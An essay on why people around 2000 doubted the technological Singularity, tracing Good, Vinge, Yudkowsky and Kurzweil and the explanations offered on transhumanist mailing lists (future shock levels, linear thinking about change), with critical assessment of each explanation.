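# Why people struggle to take the Singularity seriously

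## What the Singularity meant, and who debated it around 2000

The technological Singularity is the expected point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and the human future changes beyond recognition. By 2000 the idea had a following among transhumanists. *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation* (Jeffrey, 2025) describes transhumanism as a worldview concerned with pushing human evolution past its current limits through science and technology. Some transhumanists expected the Singularity within a few decades and wanted to know why hardly anyone outside their circle did. Several blamed the way people think about the future, while critics replied that the public had judged the idea correctly. The two sides were often talking about different things, because the word "Singularity" covered several claims and a person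 could believe some of them without the rest.

### Good's argument

The oldest of these claims comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the central passage, which Vinge (1993) reprinted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any engineer can, including machines better than itself, and these could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent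 machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

This argument depends heavily on its definition of ultraintelligence. A machine that beats people at most things but not at designing machines is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, and would not start the chain of improvements. Even a machine that meets the definition guarantees only the first improvement. The chain continues only if each improvement makes the next one reachable, and improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and a central figure in the online debates, later expressed this condition as a number in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), writing that each improvement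 must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is one half, the first improvement leads to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which adds up to a single further improvement, and the process dies out. If the average is above one, the process grows until it meets a physical limit.

The philosopher David Chalmers later broke the argument into premises that people can doubt separately. A critic who heard him speak listed them in an account on the website of the IEET, a think tank with transhumanist roots: AI will come soon, a better AI (AI+) will soon follow, and a far better one (AI++) will soon follow that. Each premise held only "absent defeaters", or unless something got in the way. The critic was unimpressed, mainly because Chalmers had declined to define AI, AI+ or AI++.

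Good spent much of his paper on the brain. He proposed a "subassembly" theory of thought, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of brain cells act together as units, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to speculate about its successors, writing that ultraintelligent machines would design those, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge later built an essay on the same difficulty of predicting what such machines would do.

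### Vinge's essay

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, spoke in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

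Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his timing mostly on hardware's steady improvement over the preceding decades.

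Vinge's explanation of why prediction fails starts with the speed at which minds solve problems. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can test each change in the world itself. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that minds able to run such simulations much faster still would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals. They would also create still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale, and at that point people would have to discard their existing models of how the world changes. He thought science-fiction writers had felt the problem first, because their job was to extrapolate technology into specific stories, and more and more of them met "an opaque wall across the future".

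Speed alone would not quite make the future impossible to foresee. A mind that thinks like a person, only faster, might do in a week what human researchers would have done in a century, and a good forecaster could perhaps say something about the results. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and thought most speculation about superintelligence stopped there. "Strong superhumanity" would differ in kind. He asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and to consider whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. If humans are like the dog, more time and effort will not help them foresee what a strongly superhuman mind would do. This is an analogy, and Vinge admitted that he had only analogies to offer for the period after the Singularity.

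The essay is less certain than its opening suggests, because Vinge allowed that the Singularity might not happen at all. He reported on a workshop in August 1992 at which most participants, all broadly friendly to machine intelligence, put computers as powerful as the brain ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If so, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". Vinge did insist that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because each advance in automation brings too great a competitive advantage for any ban to hold.

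He also wrote that critics of machine intelligence would "have good press" for a while yet, and conceded that it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before hardware matched the brain. He expected the notion to loom larger as the event approached, until it became commonplace. On this account, people doubt the Singularity because they have not yet seen much evidence for it, not because of any special defect of the imagination, and their doubt should fade as the evidence arrives.

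### Three senses of one word

Yudkowsky (2001) traced how the word's meaning changed in an earlier letter, which he reposted to a transhumanist email list as *Re: What is the singularity?* In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function goes to infinity, and physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their laws break down. Vinge borrowed it for the point where extrapolation breaks down because minds greater than ours have arrived. Others then tried to calculate the date, usually from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Others, including Yudkowsky, speculated half-seriously about what happens once AI systems do the research: if computing speed first doubles in two years, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings take only four years. Later,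 people applied the word to any graph that rose sharply, including one of world population that reached infinity in 2029 and had nothing to do with intelligence.

In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky sorted the resulting confusion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. He called the second school the "Event Horizon", an idea also known as the "prediction horizon".

| Sense | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
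|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the future | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Prediction horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future far weirder than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind can know what a superhuman one will do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
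| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, in a feedback loop | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it hits physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts the strong horizon claim, under which events after that arrival can't be predicted. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because it assumes that progress will keep its old pace even after the researchers have become vastly faster.

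It is possible to accept one of the core claims and reject another. Someone who thinks technological progress has become very slow could still expect an intelligence explosion, because a single discovery about how to build minds would be enough to start one. It is also possible to expect the explosion but deny that it makes the future beyond it wholly unpredictable. A weak chess player cannot say where a grandmaster-beating program will move, but can say with some confidence who will win. Vinge himself did not count acceleration alone as a Singularity. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took Good's intelligence explosion as the core sense of the word and set the other meanings aside.

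Because of these differences, an explanation for disbelief in one claim may not apply to another. People may resist the idea of accelerating change because they expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty. That does not obviously explain why someone who accepts every exponential curve would still doubt that a machine could redesign itself. Yudkowsky also complained about a fourth meaning, that some nerds expect an unspecified huge event, a sort of "geek religion". He blamed it on people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article. People who dismissed this fourth meaning had not yet considered any of the three claims.

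### The lists, the Institute and Kurzweil

Few of these arguments took place in universities. Good was an eminent academic, but his article went largely unappreciated at the time, as Chalmers notes. The later discussion took place mostly on internet forums and in popular media. Around 2000 the main forum was the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group formed around the philosopher Max More. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the best-known academic book on superintelligence, joined the wider transhumanist movement in the 1990s. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* calls the movement fractious and quasi-utopian.

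Smaller lists split off for people who wanted to discuss the Singularity in particular. One of them, for self-described "Singularitarians", opened on 11 April 1999. According to its announcement on the Extropians list, *LIST*, the founder approved each subscription personally. Applicants he did not already know had to send a sample first post, a reason why he "should be begging" them to join, or some other information about themselves. A movement with thousands of active members could hardly have worked that way. Another list, SL4, was named after the top level of Yudkowsky's scale of how shocking a future technology a person can consider calmly. It drew people who had already accepted the basic idea and wanted to argue about the details.

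In July 2000 the movement also gained an organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), where Yudkowsky worked as a research fellow.

Ray Kurzweil, a successful inventor and entrepreneur with a large popular readership, came to the subject from outside this circle. His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argued from long-run growth curves that the coming century would bring far more change than people expect. Many readers learned of the Singularity from him, and so understood it in the first of the three senses. This sometimes displeased list members who had learned the word from Vinge.

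### Considering, believing, acting

The phrase "taking the Singularity seriously" is as loose as the word "Singularity". In its weakest sense, it means following the argument and looking for a faulty step before laughing at the conclusion. A person can do this and still decide that the argument fails.

Taking the Singularity seriously can also mean giving it a substantial probability, as *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) does. The paper sets out the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, using estimates of the brain's processing power and of how soon computers would match it.

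For the Singularity Institute's circle, taking the Singularity seriously meant working to bring it about. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document from the same circle, set a target date of 2010 and added that 2005 would be better. By this standard, nearly everyone, including most believers, fails to take the Singularity seriously.

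An exchange on SL4 in June 2002 shows that someone could believe in the Singularity without trying to influence it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had defended Kurzweil as a man who was helping people understand the Singularity, partly because he wanted to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, answered that Kurzweil wanted only to predict it. He wrote that whenever the two of them had spoken, Kurzweil had met the idea of influencing the Singularity with "blank incomprehension". Yudkowsky thought this was because Kurzweil's case rested on inevitability. In his view, Kurzweil would see any call to action as undermining that case, because saying that people's efforts could improve the outcome means admitting that without them the Singularity might go wrong or never come.

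Yudkowsky also doubted that they meant the same event. In a recent online discussion with Vinge, Kurzweil had forecast superhuman AI for 2029 but said the Singularity would not begin to tear "the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. Yudkowsky had once asked him why AI systems thinking a million times faster than people would not speed up technology, and Kurzweil had replied that such systems were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil was applying the term "Singularity" to ordinary technological progress. He concluded that Kurzweil was "a man with an idea", whereas the list's members were people with a cause. He would think better of Kurzweil if his next book urged students into relevant careers, or if he put some money into research on modelling the brain.

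This is only Yudkowsky's side of the dispute. He was reporting conversations from memory, he worked for an organisation that needed recruits, and the message does not give Kurzweil's own account. He also granted that Kurzweil's publicity was probably a net benefit to the cause. Whether or not he was fair to Kurzweil, a person who thinks the Singularity is both certain and benign has no particular reason to change careers or give money, so a failure to act is poor evidence of disbelief.

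## The view that most people cannot adapt their concepts to an unfamiliar future

Several members of the Extropians list thought that the Singularity was too much for an ordinary mind. To consider it, a person has to reopen questions that most people regard as settled, such as whether everyone dies, whether only humans are people, and whether children will live in roughly the world their parents knew. On this view, most people cannot revise their basic concepts that much, so they reject the idea before they reach the arguments for it, while the few who take it seriously are unusually ready to make such revisions.

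History gives the view some support. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky pointed out that a film from 1950 may show a man slapping a woman, and that setting a cat on fire was a popular entertainment in the sixteenth century. He argued that something in even a good future would shock present-day people who arrived in it without adapting slowly. He had also noticed that people looking back see history moving from absurd conditions, such as women not having the vote, to normal ones. People who see history this way will probably not expect the next changes to feel abnormal.

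### The future shock levels

Yudkowsky had tried to measure this kind of resistance with a scale named after Alvin Toffler's 1970 book *Future Shock*. He described it to the list in November 1998 and published a fuller version in 1999.

| Level | What people at this level accept calmly | Typical audience |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday life | Most people, including journalists and politicians |
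| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to be a hundred, the frontier technology in *Wired* magazine | Scientists, programmers, early adopters |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, interplanetary exploration, major genetic engineering | The average science fiction fan |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), human-equivalent AI, uploading (copying a mind into a computer) | Extropians and other transhumanists |
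| SL4 | The Singularity, planet-sized computers, complete revision of the mind, the end of "life as we know it" | Singularitarians and hardly anyone else |

Each higher level preserves less of ordinary life. Virtual reality adds a gadget to a familiar life. Medical immortality removes the usual limit on lifespan but leaves a person with a body, a family and perhaps a job. Uploading takes away the body, and at SL4 even the mind may become something else.

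In the 1998 message, Yudkowsky concluded from the scale that you can't introduce anyone to an idea more than one level above their own. If virtual reality still worries someone, you can try explaining medical immortality to them, but not nanotechnology or uploading. By this rule, nobody could introduce an average person to the Singularity in one conversation, because it is four levels above theirs. He offered no data for the rule, which seems to come from his experience of explaining such ideas to many people.

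The Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, recommended the scale to its readers and told them they had probably picked the right level for themselves if the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones "flaky". The Institute called the scale a key tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate shaping of ideas so that they spread. It said that one way to move people up the scale was to choose words carefully, and that Level 4 ideas in particular could be worded in a friendlier way for newcomers. It said it was not endorsing any level as the correct one.

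That caveat matters because the test cannot distinguish a timid reader from one with sound judgment. Everyone below the top level finds the levels above them flaky, and would do so whether those levels described real possibilities or nonsense. The advice on wording is also a problem for the idea that people *cannot* adapt, because if a gentler description is enough to persuade someone, the obstacle was partly the vocabulary. Talk of "Powers" and the evaporation of life as we know it is alarming, and a newcomer might listen more patiently to a description of software that does research better than people do. But someone who accepts the gentler description may not have understood the idea behind it.

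### "Singularity Blindness"

In October 2001, list member Frederick Mann started a thread under this title. He asked whether culture conditions most people to experience and expect change as linear, and whether human brains might be partly hard-wired that way. Teachers and writers can do much more about conditioning than about wiring. Mann was thinking of growth curves, but the replies soon turned to people's reluctance to change their ideas at all.

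Natasha Vita-More, an artist and prominent transhumanist, blamed culture first. In tribal life, she wrote, families stayed close to their source of income, and disrupting it was taboo. Societies came to take pride in holding firm to their values no matter what. They admired the adventurous few, but most people preferred to leave the challenge to somebody else while they brought in the harvest. She thought this had begun to weaken in the 1960s, as more people chose lives that suited their own values. She also blamed age, since people take chances while their hormones run high but want comfort and stability by middle age. She wrote that flexible thinking is second nature to some people and "an expensive luxury" to others.

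This may well explain why people don't want their lives to change, but it is less clear why it should affect what they expect machines to do. A farmer who dreads losing his land to a motorway can still believe that it is coming, and may follow the plans more closely than anyone. Vita-More's remarks about age are also mixed, because she wrote that middle-aged people, with illness ahead of them, long for medical breakthroughs to come faster. On hard-wiring, she thought that brains would adapt to whichever kind of change survival required, linear or exponential.

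Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, argued that people imagine the future by changing one thing and following its effects while everything else stays the same. His example was a forecast from the age of horse transport that a growing population would need more transport, so horse manure would eventually choke every city. The forecaster leaves out how people respond to problems. A shortage, for instance, gives them a reason to find new resources or use the old ones better, which ends the shortage. Sandberg noted that people account for such responses in everyday planning but not when thinking about the big picture, because nobody has trained them to and until recently they had no need. He thought the cause was mainly cultural and that more and more people were already learning to think through such scenarios.

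Sandberg's diagnosis is the most hopeful in the thread and probably the most useful, but it does not single out the sceptics. The manure forecast failed by predicting too much trouble. Someone who varies one factor and freezes the rest can end up expecting far more upheaval than ever comes, and a critic could bring the same complaint against anyone who extends a curve of computing speed and holds everything else fixed. Better scenario planning would correct both mistakes. It might make some people more open to the Singularity and others less. (Mann, for his part, answered Sandberg by going back to growth curves, with a long quotation from the futurist John Smart.)

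The philosopher Mark Walker was more pessimistic about adults. He had joked that transhumanists should enrol their children in transhumanist kindergartens, following the Jesuit principle of catching them young. Another member, Emlyn O'Regan, objected that parents need only teach children to think for themselves, and that children who then failed to become transhumanists would not be at fault. Walker agreed, and distinguished education, which aims at understanding, from indoctrination, which aims at belief. But he still suspected that the movement would have to reach the young, because most adults, unlike children, are not inclined to explore or adopt radically different beliefs. If so, transhumanism might stay on the far margins of society for the foreseeable future.

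Walker's distinction between being educated about a theory and believing it is a problem for his own explanation. By his account, the person best educated about Darwin's theory might still not believe it. The same must be possible for the Singularity. An adult who declines to become a transhumanist may have been unwilling to explore the idea, or may have explored it thoroughly and not been persuaded, and counting converts does not show which.

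O'Regan also questioned whether people adapt as badly as the others supposed. He wrote that societies had adjusted easily to enormous increases in computing speed and had absorbed the internet quickly and almost painlessly. But he doubted that a society could truly adapt if the pace of change itself kept rising.

The view can be defended against O'Regan's examples, because adapting to a technology that has arrived is different from believing in one that somebody describes. People could use the internet first and adjust their ideas afterwards. In the same thread, a member signing as Rafael wrote that humans adapt to the environment they grow into, and Yudkowsky's point about slow adaptation is similar. On this weaker version of the view, people adapt their concepts well enough, but only once events have happened, and disbelief should fade as machines improve. Vinge had expected much the same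 in 1993. This version is more plausible than the original but less flattering to believers, because it implies that they accepted the idea sooner than others without having any special ability.

### A generation gap

If people fit their ideas to the world they grew up in, the young should find the Singularity easier to accept. Yudkowsky (1997) offered himself as an example in *Singularity*, a message subtitled "Generation gap", which replied to a warning that most people would find the mailing list's ideas horrifying and might panic. He was eighteen and had used a Mac Plus since he was about seven. He described growing up in two realities, ordinary life and the world inside the computer, where the laws changed all the time and only Moore's law stayed constant. He wrote that older people had adapted to the internet without trouble but might find the Singularity frightening, as Vinge did,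 while he found it "warm and cozy".

He suggested a possible mechanism, a "maturation window" in childhood when the brain settles what it will regard as a person. A baby takes a wind-up car for an animal because it moves by itself. A child who has a computer early enough might grow up to see computers as people rather than aliens, with as little reasoning as the baby. Anyone can learn to use a computer later in life, but the window for coming to see it as a person would have closed.

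The message also contains a simpler explanation that fits badly with this one. Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity had once excited and shocked him but no longer did, because he was used to it. People can get used to things at any age. A year later, describing the shock levels, he said that he had not yet been at SL4 when he wrote his first long essay on the Singularity, because he was still too enthusiastic. By his own account, a childhood with computers had not been enough, and he had also needed repeated exposure to the idea. Vinge is an odd case for the theory as well, because he had done more than anyone to work out the concept, in middle age, and it still frightened him.

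The warning had come from Damien Sullivan, who replied within hours. Sullivan, who was twenty-two, asked what Yudkowsky meant by "your generation". He said he was afraid of being wiped out, not uncomfortable with computers or with being uploaded. He compared two fictional futures. In the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, enormously powerful artificial Minds live alongside humans and respect them, and Sullivan would happily have uploaded himself there and grown into a Mind. The Blight, in a novel by Vinge, is a malevolent superintelligence. He argued that the two futures differ in ethics, not in technical capability or machine intelligence. He wanted to know that the Amish would still be farming in Pennsylvania, because a civilisation that left them alone would be safe for everyone else.

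Sullivan had no difficulty with the concepts. He thought about uploading more concretely than most advocates did, and said that half the time he regarded himself as an AI "trapped in a male human body". He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how it might turn out. That objection was worth answering, and anyone who classed his alarm as future shock would have missed it.

The question of age came up again in October 2001, when a list member wondered whether young people expect faster change than people who have been adults for decades. Dan Clemmensen replied that he was in his fifties and expected the Singularity sooner than Yudkowsky did. That summer, in *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen* (2001), he had told the list that he worked on equipment for the core of the internet and still held to his 1996 prediction of a Singularity by 2006 at the latest. Yudkowsky, who had just turned twenty-two, gave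 a curve that peaked between 2008 and 2010. Another member, Spike Jones, expected to wait about fifty years.

Yudkowsky treated the matter as closed ("So much for that") too quickly. One man in his fifties can't refute a tendency, especially a man on a mailing list for people who like this sort of idea, and nobody in the exchange had collected ages and dates from a larger group. A rival theory about age also predicts the reverse. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that people tend to place their predictions just before the end of their own expected lives. If he is right, older people should expect the Singularity sooner. Clemmensen's date of 2006 fits neither theory particularly well, since a man of his age could expect to live well past it.

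Michael Lorrey also described an extreme generation gap, but one that depends less on people's ages than on "the version numbers" of their operating systems. He did so in a two-week debate about Vinge's Singularity on the Extropians list, to which Vinge sent replies (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Lorrey proposed that the gap arises because a singularity is only the horizon of a given person's vision. As people grow more capable they see further, so the horizon recedes and nobody ever reaches it. He wrote that he and others on the list could imagine greater things in store for humanity than "the average broom pusher" could, and that to some people the civilisation they were building on the internet must already look superhuman. The writer Damien Broderick replied sarcastically that this was undoubtedly why such people used awe-struck terms of worship like "geek" and "nerd".

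Broderick's joke works because Lorrey had no evidence about what broom pushers can imagine. Most of the diagnoses on the list also lacked evidence, though they were more polite. The people who made them counted themselves as exceptions and were describing the minds of people who were not there to reply.

Vinge's answer to Lorrey was more careful. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would experience the change as a horizon. But he disliked the word because it suggested the technological horizons of the past, which "the innate flexibility of the human mind" could accommodate. He thought the coming change would more likely resemble the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. Vinge therefore believed that people in general were flexible enough to adapt to past technological change but not to the Singularity, and he made no exception for his readers.

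### Calmness and belief

Yudkowsky meant the shock levels, the most developed form of the view, to measure what people can take in stride, not what they disbelieve. In October 2000 a list member suggested that New Agers score as high as Extropians and merely lack the discipline of critical thinking. Yudkowsky replied that someone at SL2 can think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair", whereas New Agers were somewhere around SL −3, since pyramids could still impress them. He conceded that just about everyone now used the levels to describe what people find fascinating, and said he should probably revise the document accordingly.

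This was a reminder of the 1998 message, which already said that the levels measure calm acceptance and that someone who hears about uploading too early might believe it but will be frightened. A low level therefore predicts alarm, which can accompany belief. To explain disbelief, the view needs a further claim, perhaps that frightened people look for reasons to dismiss what frightens them. Some people surely do, but others join a campaign to stop it, as Sullivan had feared they would.

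People can also be calm about a future they don't believe in. The post *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* treated shock levels as beliefs about which technologies will arrive, and several commenters objected. One compared the levels to a fear of heights, which fades in a person who stands near a cliff every day for a month, even though their opinions about cliffs need not change. Another had gone through the whole process that was supposed to produce conviction, but was no longer a Singularitarian. He was comfortable discussing any scenario, but added that this "doesn't mean I believe it's actually going to happen". He also observed that people at higher levels consider those levels more correct, while people at lower levels think the same about each step down, and that some people do move down.

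Steve Nichols had been a similar case in the extropian debates. He had his own "brand" of post-human philosophy, yet he put the Singularity on a par with millennial cults and the Y2K scare, though he said its date was easier to move. His skepticism can't have come from an attachment to conventional ideas about the human future.

The post's main argument is useful even if it misdescribes the levels, because it explains how a person with no mental rigidity could sound like SL0. Suppose two futurists consider four imaginable technologies: molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion. An ignorant futurist gives each a 20% chance of arriving within a century. A knowledgeable one gives molecular manufacturing 70%, faster-than-light travel 8%, and the other two 1% each. Both expect 0.8 new technologies on average (4 × 0.2 = 0.7 + 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.01). Suppose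 each then describes *the* future, including only what they think is more likely than not. The ignorant futurist leaves out all four technologies and describes a world like today's. The knowledgeable one describes a world with molecular manufacturing, and appears to be at SL3.

The first futurist gives psychic powers a one in five chance, and so has no trouble with strange ideas. The resulting picture is dull because it reports a single outcome instead of a range of possible ones. The post makes an exception for SL4, because SL4 concerns the implications of one powerful technology rather than the sum of many. But rounding unlikely outcomes down to zero seems to have the same effect there. Someone who gives superhuman AI a 20% chance this century will leave it out of any single picture of the future, and will sound like a person who has never considered it.

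### Nobody has the picture

The idea of the Singularity itself poses a deeper problem for this view. If the strong form of Vinge's prediction horizon is correct, nobody can picture life after the Singularity, including those who believe it is coming. A sceptic's failure to imagine it would therefore not be a sign of any special defect.

Hal Finney, a programmer, examined a comparison that people on the list liked to use, that a posthuman will be to a human as a human is to an insect. The comparison implies that any attempt to analyse posthumans is hopeless, because insects understand nothing about human society. Finney thought it was too loose, since insects probably don't understand anything in our sense of the word. They do have a working model of the world, which lets a butterfly find flowers, avoid predators and tell when it is hungry. He thought the proper question was whether that model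 predicts humans about as well as it predicts everything else, at the level of detail the butterfly needs.

By that standard, the butterfly does quite well. It avoids large animals, including humans, and this works because some humans do try to catch butterflies. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have lived off people for a very long time without predicting anything else about them. Finney argued that humans might similarly be able to draw some simple conclusions about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts. He suggested that the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning from basic principles of selection and evolution might be an example.

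Finney's argument leaves room for some foresight, but it does not restore the believers' advantage over other people. He thinks people can reach only crude conclusions, such as "possible threat", and an ordinary person can reach those without any training in transhumanism. Examples include Sullivan's fear of being wiped out and the alarm of a newcomer who hears about the Singularity several shock levels too early.

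Believers often admitted that they had no clear picture of the Singularity. John Grigg wrote that he lacked the others' understanding of it and had simply assumed that the world would be "UTTERLY TRANSFORMED" by his early sixties. His only detail was that Yudkowsky would walk through the streets with a big smile, out of nostalgia for walking and smiling. Spike Jones, who expected the Singularity in about fifty years, had gone over it about twenty times and was as baffled as ever. Clemmensen, one of the list's firmest believers, thought that humans cannot analyse a superintelligence at all, so efforts to make one friendly were misdirected.

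Believers who did form a picture of the Singularity tended to build it from what they already knew. During the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky wrote a parody in biblical verse in which the Singularity reveals itself to each man according to his profession. Vinge, the mathematician, finds it unknowable. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnologist, sees it as complete control over matter, and Hanson finds that it will proceed at a rapid but knowable pace, like other economic revolutions. Yudkowsky included himself as a man who loved intelligence and therefore exalted the Singularity above everything. The parody is well observed, and if it is also fair, the people who took the Singularity most seriously mostly stretched the concepts of their own trades to cover an unfamiliar future rather than adapting them to it.

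It may still be true that believers are more willing than other people to accept that something they cannot picture will happen. That would be a difference in attitude, but not obviously in ability. Whether this willingness is wise depends on how good the reasons are for expecting the event, and a person can ask for those reasons without having any trouble imagining what comes after. No one on the lists found out whether the people who struggled most to imagine the future were also the ones who doubted the Singularity.

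## The view that people expect change to continue in a straight line

People may also doubt the Singularity because they expect change to continue at its current pace. On this view, sceptics can have flexible concepts and no fear of the future and still make this mistake. Ray Kurzweil made this argument central to his case for the Singularity in 2001, and the Extropians knew it well. In February of that year, J. R. Molloy copied Kurzweil's long précis of a planned book, *The Singularity Is Near*, to their mailing list in case it disappeared from the web.

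### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of technological progress with a "historical exponential" one. People who hold the first view assume that progress will continue at its current rate. Kurzweil thought the rate was doubling about every ten years, and he gave two reasons why people miss this. The first is that a short piece of an exponential curve is almost a straight line, and recent experience dominates people's memories. The second is that people get used to a faster pace, so even those who have lived through the acceleration tend to project only the recent rate. Kurzweil wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that earlier generations also expected the future to resemble their present and were mostly right, because the exponential trends of a thousand years ago were still too flat to notice.

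In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said that people readily agree that technical change is accelerating, as they would agree with "motherhood and apple pie", but don't work the idea into their expectations. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*, he said that even sophisticated scientists take a linear perspective.

Kurzweil's favourite example was a Nobel prize-winner who had said on a panel that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil answered that a hundred years was a reasonable estimate of the progress required at the 2001 rate, but that with the rate doubling every decade it would take only 25 calendar years. He assumed that the panellist had estimated the work and divided it by the current rate of progress. The panellist may have already allowed for acceleration and still meant a hundred calendar years, because the problem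 looked very hard. Anyone who treats every distant date as a linear projection will never recognise a sceptical forecast that allows for acceleration.

Kurzweil's best-known figure is that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. His numbers fit a simple sum in which the rate doubles every decade and each whole decade is counted at its final rate. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The same method gives his figure of 25 years for the first hundred years of progress (20 + 40 + half of 80). If the rate instead rises smoothly through each decade, the century's total is about 14,800 years and the first hundred years of progress take about thirty, which makes little difference to his argument.

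It matters much more that half of the total falls in the last decade. Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of his 2005 talk, puts the next ninety years at 10,000 years of change and the next hundred at 20,000. The 20,000-year figure therefore depends on the doubling continuing into the 2090s. If the rate doubled for fifty years and then held steady, the century would bring roughly 2,200 years of progress. That is a ninth of Kurzweil's figure but still 22 times what a linear thinker expects, so his point holds even if the doubling stops halfway through the century.

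Kurzweil needs a unit of progress, but it is not clear what a year of progress is. Some of his evidence consists of measurements. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. But the quantity that doubles every decade is what he called the paradigm shift rate, and measuring it requires deciding which changes count as paradigm shifts and how large each one is. Kurzweil judged that the first twenty years of the twentieth century saw more advancement than the whole of the nineteenth. A historian could disagree with that judgment without expecting change to continue in a straight line.

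### The chessboard

In a passage Mann quoted in the "Singularity Blindness" thread, John Smart gave two explanations of why growth surprises people. The first, which he credited to Arthur Clarke, Francis Crick and Kurzweil, is that human minds seem to build linear models, at least as a first approximation. The second, which would apply even to minds without this habit, is that exponential systems look linear before they reach their "blowup" phase, so slow observers of a fast system keep being surprised.

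Smart illustrated this with the legend of the inventor of chess, which Kurzweil also liked to tell. The inventor asks his ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The eighth square holds 128 grains. The thirty-second holds about 2.1 billion, and the first half of the board holds about 4.3 billion, which Kurzweil compared to the yield of one large field. The thirty-third square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together. After 63 doublings (Smart said 64, but the first grain is not a doubling), the board holds a total of 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains (Teichman and Zamir, 2022). Kurzweil calculated that, at ten grains to the square inch, the fields would have to cover twice the surface of the Earth. He added that computers had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War, which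 put them just into the second half of the board.

Smart wrote that people expect exponential change wisely when they think about next year's computers, but less wisely in some of their other short-term hopes for technology. In his view, then, people don't always expect too little. Those who have watched computers improve for years can evidently learn to expect a doubling, and can then expect the same of technologies that won't double.

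### O'Regan's correction

The day after Mann's message, another member, signing as Zero, repeated the idea that progress is barely noticeable at first because an exponential curve starts out flat. Emlyn O'Regan replied that exponential curves are never flat, and that from any point on one, the curve looks mostly flat behind and steep ahead. He thought curves of technology look flat at the start only because people have drawn a smooth line through separate events. In the history of transport, for example, everybody walked for a long time and then somebody rode a horse, a sudden jump that was perhaps larger in relative terms than any since.

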